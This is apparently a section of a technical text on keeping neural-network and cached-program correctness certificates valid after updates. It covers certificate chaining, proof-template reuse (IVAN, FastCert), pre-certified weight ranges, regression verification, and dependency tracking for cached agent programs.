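A solver can reuse part of a failed check. Suppose it tests whether the altered network h from the running example stays within 0.15 of g on [-3, 3]. It finds the counterexample x = 3, but it also establishes that no violation can occur while ReLU(x - 1) is off, because the two outputs are then equal. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) use the term "conflict" for a combination of switch settings under which no violation is possible. They prove that conflicts stay valid if the domain or the set of forbidden outputs shrinks, as the latter does when ε grows. If the developers now restrict h to [-3,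 2.5], the solver only has to examine the inputs with the unit on, where the difference is at most 0.15. If they enlarged the domain or reduced ε instead, the solver would have to discard the conflict.

The method made the verifier Marabou up to 1.9 times faster. The network has to stay the same, and the tests concerned properties of single networks. A product network is a single network, so the theorem covers equivalence queries too.

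### Chaining certificates

Suppose a fast policy f_1 has a certificate against the reference procedure r, and developers update it to f_2. They can check f_2 against r directly, or check f_2 against f_1 and combine the two certificates. Comparing f_2 with f_1 is often easier because two versions of one network usually have similar weights, and differential verification works well on such pairs. The combined certificate holds only on inputs covered by both certificates.

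| Relation that both certificates establish | What follows for r and f_2 |
|---|---|
| Strict equality | Strict equality |
| Refinement | Refinement |
| ε-equivalence with ε_1 and ε_2, in the same norm | ε-equivalence with ε_1 + ε_2 |
| Top-1, ties go to the lowest index | Top-1 |
| Top-1 with the tie rule of Teuber and colleagues | Top-1, if both certificates run in the same direction |
| δ-top-1 | Nothing in general |
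| Disagreement on at most a share p_1 and p_2 of inputs | Disagreement on at most p_1 + p_2 |

Epsilon errors add because of the triangle inequality:

||r(x) - f_2(x)|| ≤ ||r(x) - f_1(x)|| + ||f_1(x) - f_2(x)||

Suppose the application allows a total error of 0.10, the first certificate proves a bound of 0.06, and each update changes the output by at most 0.015. The bound is 0.075 after one update and 0.09 after two. A third update would raise it to 0.105, so the developers have to check that version directly against the reference procedure. If the direct check proves a bound of 0.07, they can make two more updates without exceeding the limit.

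The sum is a worst-case bound. Changing the weight in h from 0.9 to 0.95 changes the output by up to 0.1, so chaining gives a bound of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. But the true error falls to 0.1, because the change moves h closer to the reference procedure. An update may therefore be within tolerance even when its chained bound is not, which is a reason to run the direct check before rejecting it.

If f_1 refines r and f_2 refines f_1, then f_2 also refines r, because every output f_2 can give is one f_1 can give, and r permits all of f_1's outputs. However, requiring f_2 to refine f_1 can be stricter than necessary. If r permits -1 and 1, f_1 always returns -1 and f_2 always returns 1, then both refine r, but f_2 doesn't refine f_1.

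The direction of a top-1 certificate matters when scores can tie. Under the rule of Teuber and colleagues, every action with the top score in the old network must also have the top score in the new one, so the set of top actions can never shrink along a chain. For example, if r has scores (0.4, 0.6) and f_1 has (0.5, 0.5), the check from r to f_1 passes because action 2 still has the top score. If f_2 has scores (0.6, 0.4), the check from f_1 to f_2 fails because action 2 no longer has the top score. But the reverse check, with f_2 as the reference, passes. The two certificates then seem to connect r with f_2, although r and f_2 choose different actions. Under the lowest-index rule, each network chooses exactly one action per input, so direction doesn't matter.

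The confidence-based relation isn't transitive, so certifying f_1 against r and f_2 against f_1 doesn't certify f_2 against r. Suppose δ is 0.9 and, on some input, r picks action A with confidence 0.95, f_1 picks A with confidence 0.6, and f_2 picks B. The certificate for f_1 holds because f_1 and r both pick A. The certificate for f_2 holds because f_1's confidence is below δ, so f_2 doesn't have to agree with it. But r's confidence is above δ, so f_2 would have to pick A to be certified against r.

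One remedy is to require full top-1 equivalence for the update. Another is to bound how much confidence can fall between r and f_1. If f_1's raw scores are within ε of r's, the odds c/(1 - c) for a confidence c can shrink by a factor of at most e^(2ε). For example, if r's confidence is 0.9, its odds are 9. With ε = 0.1, the odds in f_1 are then at least 9e^(-0.2) ≈ 7.4, which is a confidence of about 0.88. A certificate for the update with δ = 0.88 therefore covers every input where r's confidence is at least 0.9.

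When disagreement rates are estimated from samples, the chances of error also add up. Two upper limits of 0.3%, each with 95% confidence, combine into a limit of 0.6% with 90% confidence. A direct comparison of f_2 with r on 1,000 new inputs that finds no disagreement would give a limit of 0.3% with 95% confidence. Chaining is therefore worthwhile here only if the reference procedure takes too long to run again.

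### Reusing an old proof for a changed network

An update can also be too large for chaining. The developers then need a new proof, but the old one may shorten the work.

A proof template is a stored result about the later layers of a network. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, use templates as follows:

1. Pass an input region through the network and record the range of values at some middle layer.
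2. Widen those ranges as far as the remaining layers still provably give acceptable outputs. The widened ranges are the template.
3. Pass a new input region through the network as far as that layer.
4. If its values lie inside the template, stop, because the rest of the proof already exists. Otherwise, continue as usual.

The running example shows why this can work for regions that don't overlap. Suppose the property is that g never pushes with more than 1. Let p_1 = ReLU(x + 1) and p_2 = ReLU(x - 1). The template "p_1 is in [0, 4] and p_2 is 0" guarantees this property because the output, 1 - p_1 + p_2, is then at most 1. The region [-3, -2] gives p_1 = 0 and p_2 = 0, and the region [-0.5, 0.5] gives p_1 in [0.5, 1.5] and p_2 = 0, so both satisfy the template.

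On a handwritten-digit classifier, Fischer and colleagues compared arbitrary changes to a 2-by-2-pixel patch with small changes to every pixel. Although these produce very different sets of images, the range of values for the patch changes lay inside the range for the small changes 61% of the time at the first layer and 83% at the fifth.

They reused templates on one unchanged network, but the method also shows what an update invalidates. A template's validity depends only on the layers after it. If retraining changes only earlier layers, the template stays valid, but each region has to be passed up to it again. If retraining changes a later layer, the template needs a new proof. Changing g into h is such a case, and one calculation is enough to show that 1 - p_1 + 0.9p_2 is also at most 1 on the template. An earlier method by Ugare, Singh and Misailovic adapts templates to a slightly altered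 network.

IVAN, the tool in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), keeps the search tree of the old proof instead. The leaves of this tree are the parts that branch and bound proved without further splitting. IVAN starts the new proof at those leaves and skips the attempts that failed last time.

In the paper's worked example, the old proof needed nine bound calculations. Four gave bounds that were too loose, and five succeeded. Starting the new proof from the leaves takes only five calculations. IVAN also removes splits that barely tightened the bounds, which reduces the example to three calculations. It prioritizes the kinds of split that helped most, and if a leaf fails on the new network, IVAN splits it further.

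Reusing the old proof is sound because IVAN takes only the list of parts from it. The parts cover every case regardless of the weights, and IVAN proves each one again for the new network. The splits that define the parts refer to particular ReLUs, so both networks must have the same architecture.

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits. The table compares IVAN's total time with the time needed to verify from scratch, over the problems the ordinary verifier could solve.

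| Network | Speed-up, 16-bit weights | Speed-up, 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| Digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 |
| Digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 |
| Small photographs, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 |
| Small photographs, wider network | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| Small photographs, deeper network | 3.21 | 1.25 |

The geometric mean speed-up was 3.8 on ACAS Xu and 2.4 on the image classifiers. In the best case, the time fell from 75.54 seconds to 1.73. Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights more than rounding to 16, and it gave smaller speed-ups for every network. On the wider photograph network with 8-bit weights, starting from the old leaves without the other improvements was slower than starting from scratch.

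These results concern properties of a single network. For images, IVAN proves robustness, meaning that small changes to an image don't change its class, and for ACAS Xu it proves the standard safety properties. In principle, it could start an equivalence proof from the old tree of a product network, provided the retrained network kept its architecture. VeryDiff's list of input boxes could also be a starting point. Reuse would save time on pairs that a verifier can already handle, but a two- to fourfold speed-up would help little with pairs that have exponentially more cases.

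### Where template reuse stops helping

Checking whether a region fits a template takes time, which is wasted if it doesn't fit. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied when using templates saves time overall. Suppose a template sits after layer k of a network with L layers, and a share ρ of the regions fit it. If every layer takes equally long, the template saves a share ρ(L - k)/L of the computation, before subtracting the time spent building and checking templates. In a seven-layer network, a 60% match rate after layer 2 saves 43%, while a 95% match rate after layer 6 saves only 14% because just one layer remains.

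The match rate depends on which ReLUs are unstable. If a unit can have either sign in one region, it can have either sign in every template that contains the region. So a template that covers many regions has all of their unstable units. Each unstable unit loosens the bounds, and with too many, the template can't be proved.

Das and colleagues therefore measure the share of neurons in a layer that are jointly stable, meaning stable in at least a given percentage of the regions. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons and each of 100 regions leaves ten of them unstable. If the same ten are unstable every time, 95% of the neurons are jointly stable across all regions and one template may be enough. If the ten vary from region to region, every neuron could be unstable in at least one region, and no useful template would cover them all.

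Joint stability was usually low in the first layer and higher in later ones. Networks trained for provable robustness generally matched templates more often than ordinary networks did. But high joint stability doesn't guarantee a match. In networks for small photographs, some early layers were stable across regions but still matched poorly because the ranges of values didn't line up.

The researchers' tool, FastCert, tries out templates on 200 sample regions per image, then chooses which layers to place them after or turns them off. They compared it with an earlier fixed policy that always places one template after layer 2 and one after layer 3. On one digit network, the fixed policy matched 0.5% of the regions and slowed verification by 9%. FastCert chose other layers, matched 89%, and made verification 1.17 times as fast as without templates. In settings where templates didn't help, the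 fixed policy slowed verification by 1–14%, while FastCert slowed it by 1.6% on average.

Over all 48 settings, FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy on average. The fixed policy also uses templates, so this gain comes only from choosing them better. Compared with using no templates, FastCert was at best 2.10 times as fast.

These results all concern the robustness of an unchanged network around single images. An equivalence template would have to bound the values in both networks and the difference between them, so a match would have to meet more conditions. It would be sensible to measure the match rate on a small sample before relying on templates for equivalence checking.

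### Certifying weight changes in advance

Developers can also prove equivalence for a whole range of weights before they retrain. In the running example, let the last weight of h be w instead of 0.9. The error against g is then at most 2|1 - w|, so every w between 0.95 and 1.05 gives a 0.1-equivalent network. If retraining produces w = 0.93, the developers can use 0.95 instead without a new check.

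The range for w narrows if other weights may change too. If the weight on ReLU(x + 1) is v, the error can reach 4|1 - v| + 2|1 - w|. Allowing v to vary by 0.01 uses 0.04 of the tolerance, so w can change by at most 0.03 in either direction. In a real network, the tolerance has to cover changes to thousands of weights.

IVAN includes a theorem for changes to the last layer. If the old proof succeeded with some margin, its tree also works for every new last layer that is close enough to the old one. The permitted change is the margin divided by both the largest size of the values entering that layer and the length of the vector that defines the property. For a margin of 0.5, values of size up to 10 and a vector of length 1, the new weights may differ from the old ones by up to 0.05 in Euclidean distance.

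In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) search for such regions across whole networks. They look for a large box or zonotope around the current weights in which every weight setting meets a performance requirement. After retraining the network by any method and on any data, they move the new weights to a point inside the region. If the network has to keep its performance on several earlier tasks, the new weights must lie in the regions for all of them.

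The requirement is an average over inputs, which in the experiments is accuracy on an earlier task. This prevents the network from forgetting the task, but individual answers can still change. The framework would also allow a limit on how often the new network disagrees with the old one, which would be closer to equivalence. That guarantee would still cover only the rate of disagreement, not every input, and it would be statistical because the researchers estimate averages from a finite sample.

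### When the reference program changes

If the reference procedure is a program, such as a planner, a new version may still compute the same function. Proving this carries the fast policy's certificate over without touching the network. Godlin and Strichman developed a method for such proofs, which they presented in *Regression Verification* (2009). It works as follows:

1. Match each function in the old program with its counterpart in the new one, and rewrite loops as functions that call themselves.
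2. Start with the functions that call no others, and work upwards.
3. In each pair, replace matched calls by the same unknown function. The solver may assume only that it returns equal outputs for equal inputs.
4. Ask the solver whether the two bodies can return different results. If they can't, treat the pair as equal from then on.

Suppose a planner adds up the cost of a route with n steps. Both the old and new versions return 0 when n = 0. Otherwise, the old version returns step(n) + cost(n - 1), and the new version returns cost(n - 1) + step(n). If we replace the inner calls to cost with the same unknown function S, these become step(n) + S(n - 1) and S(n - 1) + step(n), which are equal whatever S is. The solver doesn't have to follow the calls down to zero, so the proof covers routes of any length.

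Assuming that the inner calls agree isn't circular, because the proof is by induction. The deepest call in a run makes no further calls, so its result doesn't depend on the assumption. The call above it then receives equal results in both versions, and so on up to the top.

The method can raise false alarms because it ignores what the called function does. Suppose the new version also returns step(1) directly when n = 1. The old version returns step(1) + S(0), and the solver may set S(0) = 5, although the real value is 0. Expanding the old call once, so that it returns 0, removes the alarm.

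The induction establishes only partial equivalence, which means that the two versions return the same result whenever both stop. A new planner that never stops is partially equivalent to every old one, so the developers also need to prove that both versions stop on the same inputs.

If the old and new versions of the reference procedure give different outputs for some inputs, the developers may be able to prove that the versions agree outside a stated set of inputs. The fast policy then needs a new check only on that set. The method requires source code with a defined meaning, so it suits planners, optimisers and programs that generate tables. It can't compare two versions of a language model's open-ended reasoning.

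### When a table changes

The work needed to keep a certificate valid after a change depends on whether a table or a network changed. Changing one table entry leaves the other entries as they were, but changing one network weight can alter the output for almost any input.

Suppose engineers correct 1,000 entries in the table behind a Safety Net, the combination of a network and an exception table. They run the unchanged network on those 1,000 grid points, store the new entry in the exception table wherever the network's advisory differs from it, and delete any existing exception wherever the two match. The earlier checks on all other grid points remain valid, because neither the table nor the network has changed there. If the engineers retrain the network instead, they have to run it on every grid point, including those it used to get right.

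At the speed Christensen and colleagues measured for HCAS, rechecking a retrained network takes about a second, so there is little reason to avoid it. Rechecking the full-range grid, which they estimate at 1.2 billion points, would take almost seven hours, while rechecking only 1,000 changed entries would take a fraction of a second.

A proof for the space between grid points needs slightly more work. The boxes in the earlier Safety Net study are three-dimensional, so each entry is a corner of up to eight boxes. If the developers saved the list of advisories that the network can give in each box, they can compare these lists with the new corners instead of running the verifier again.

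A small change to the model behind a table can change many entries. A new penalty in one state affects the scores of every state that can lead to it. The engineers should therefore compare the old and new tables entry by entry, rather than infer from their edit which entries changed.

### When a cached agent program goes out of date

A cached program can become wrong when something it relies on changes, even if its own code does not. It may rely on the skill's instructions, the tools and libraries it calls, the format of the data, and the model whose reasoning it replaces.

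A version key is the simplest protection. The software computes a short fingerprint of everything the program relies on and stores it with the program. Before each reuse, it recomputes the fingerprint and, if it has changed, discards the program and returns to live reasoning. This also discards good programs, since even correcting a spelling mistake in a skill changes the fingerprint. That matters little for SkillCache, which recovered its compilation cost after one or two reuses on average. Hosted models are harder to include in the key because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Repeating test prompts, such as the near-ties that Chauvin and colleagues monitor, can reveal such a change.

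Dependency tracking records which items each program or proof relies on. After a change, the software rechecks only the changed items and whatever depends on them, directly or indirectly, and keeps the other results. *Learning to Formulate* (2026), which describes an agent that designs computing systems and proves each step, includes a theorem about when this is sound. The record must be complete and must contain no circular dependencies, which would let a proof justify itself. The software must also recheck every affected item, each one after the items it relies on.

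Completeness is the difficult condition for agents. Suppose the agent that compiled the tax program read the 20% rate from a file during the original run and wrote it into the code. The finished program never opens that file, so software that records which files the program opens will miss the link. The system therefore has to record everything the compiling agent read, as well as what the finished program reads.

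Replay can catch some dependencies that nobody recorded. After a change, the software reruns the program on stored requests and checks the results. If the reference procedure has changed, the software has to check them against fresh live reasoning, at least on a sample of requests, because the stored answers may be out of date. For example, if the tax rate rises, a check against the stored answers would pass the outdated program and fail a correct one.

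### CPU-ARC's rule for changed functions

CPU-ARC, from Belcak and colleagues, is a cache of small Python functions. A function calls another by describing what it needs in words, not by name, and the system runs the function whose description is most similar. Under CPU-ARC's update rule, callers of a changed function need no update as long as its new description entails the old one. For example, "sort any list" entails "sort a list of numbers", since a function that can sort any list can also sort a list of numbers.

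The rule is based on refinement, which is a sound idea. If a new function accepts every input the old one accepted, and its results still fully meet the old description, then callers who relied only on that description are safe. But the rule compares the functions' descriptions, not the results that callers get from the code.

A description can leave out details that callers rely on. For example, an update could make a function that converts Celsius to kelvin add 273.15 instead of 273 without changing its description. The new description entails the old one because they are identical, but every result increases by 0.15. This is an improvement for some callers, but the old and new results aren't strictly equal, so a certificate for the old calculation no longer applies.

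Ordinary language is also ambiguous, so a new description may not entail the old one even when it appears to. Suppose developers generalise "count the divisors of a positive whole number" to "count the divisors of any whole number except zero". A function written to the new description may well count negative divisors too, and it would then return 18 for 196 where the old one returned 9. No sound checker exists that can decide whether one English sentence entails another.

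The search causes a more serious problem, because it ranks functions by similarity and doesn't test for entailment. Suppose a caller's request is "round the result to a whole number", and the search has always returned a function that rounds to the nearest whole number. Developers then generalise a different function from "round a price down to whole dollars" to "round a result down to a whole number". The request may now be closer to this description, in which case 2.7 becomes 2 instead of 3. Neither the caller nor the function it used to call has changed, and the program raises no error that would send the question to the large model.

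A more general description lets more callers use a function, which Belcak and colleagues present as an advantage. It also means that each call potentially depends on every description in the cache. A complete record of dependencies would have to include all of them, so changing any description could require new checks throughout the cache.

Developers could remove this problem by pinning each call to the function and version it was tested with. Callers would then move to a new version only after a check. Many of these functions are a few lines of ordinary Python, so developers could often prove that the old and new code agree on the old inputs. Where a function calls a language model, they could run both versions on recorded inputs and keep the old one for existing callers if the results differ. Pinning gives up some of the automatic reuse that descriptions make possible, but a certificate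 for a cached program needs to state which code it covers.
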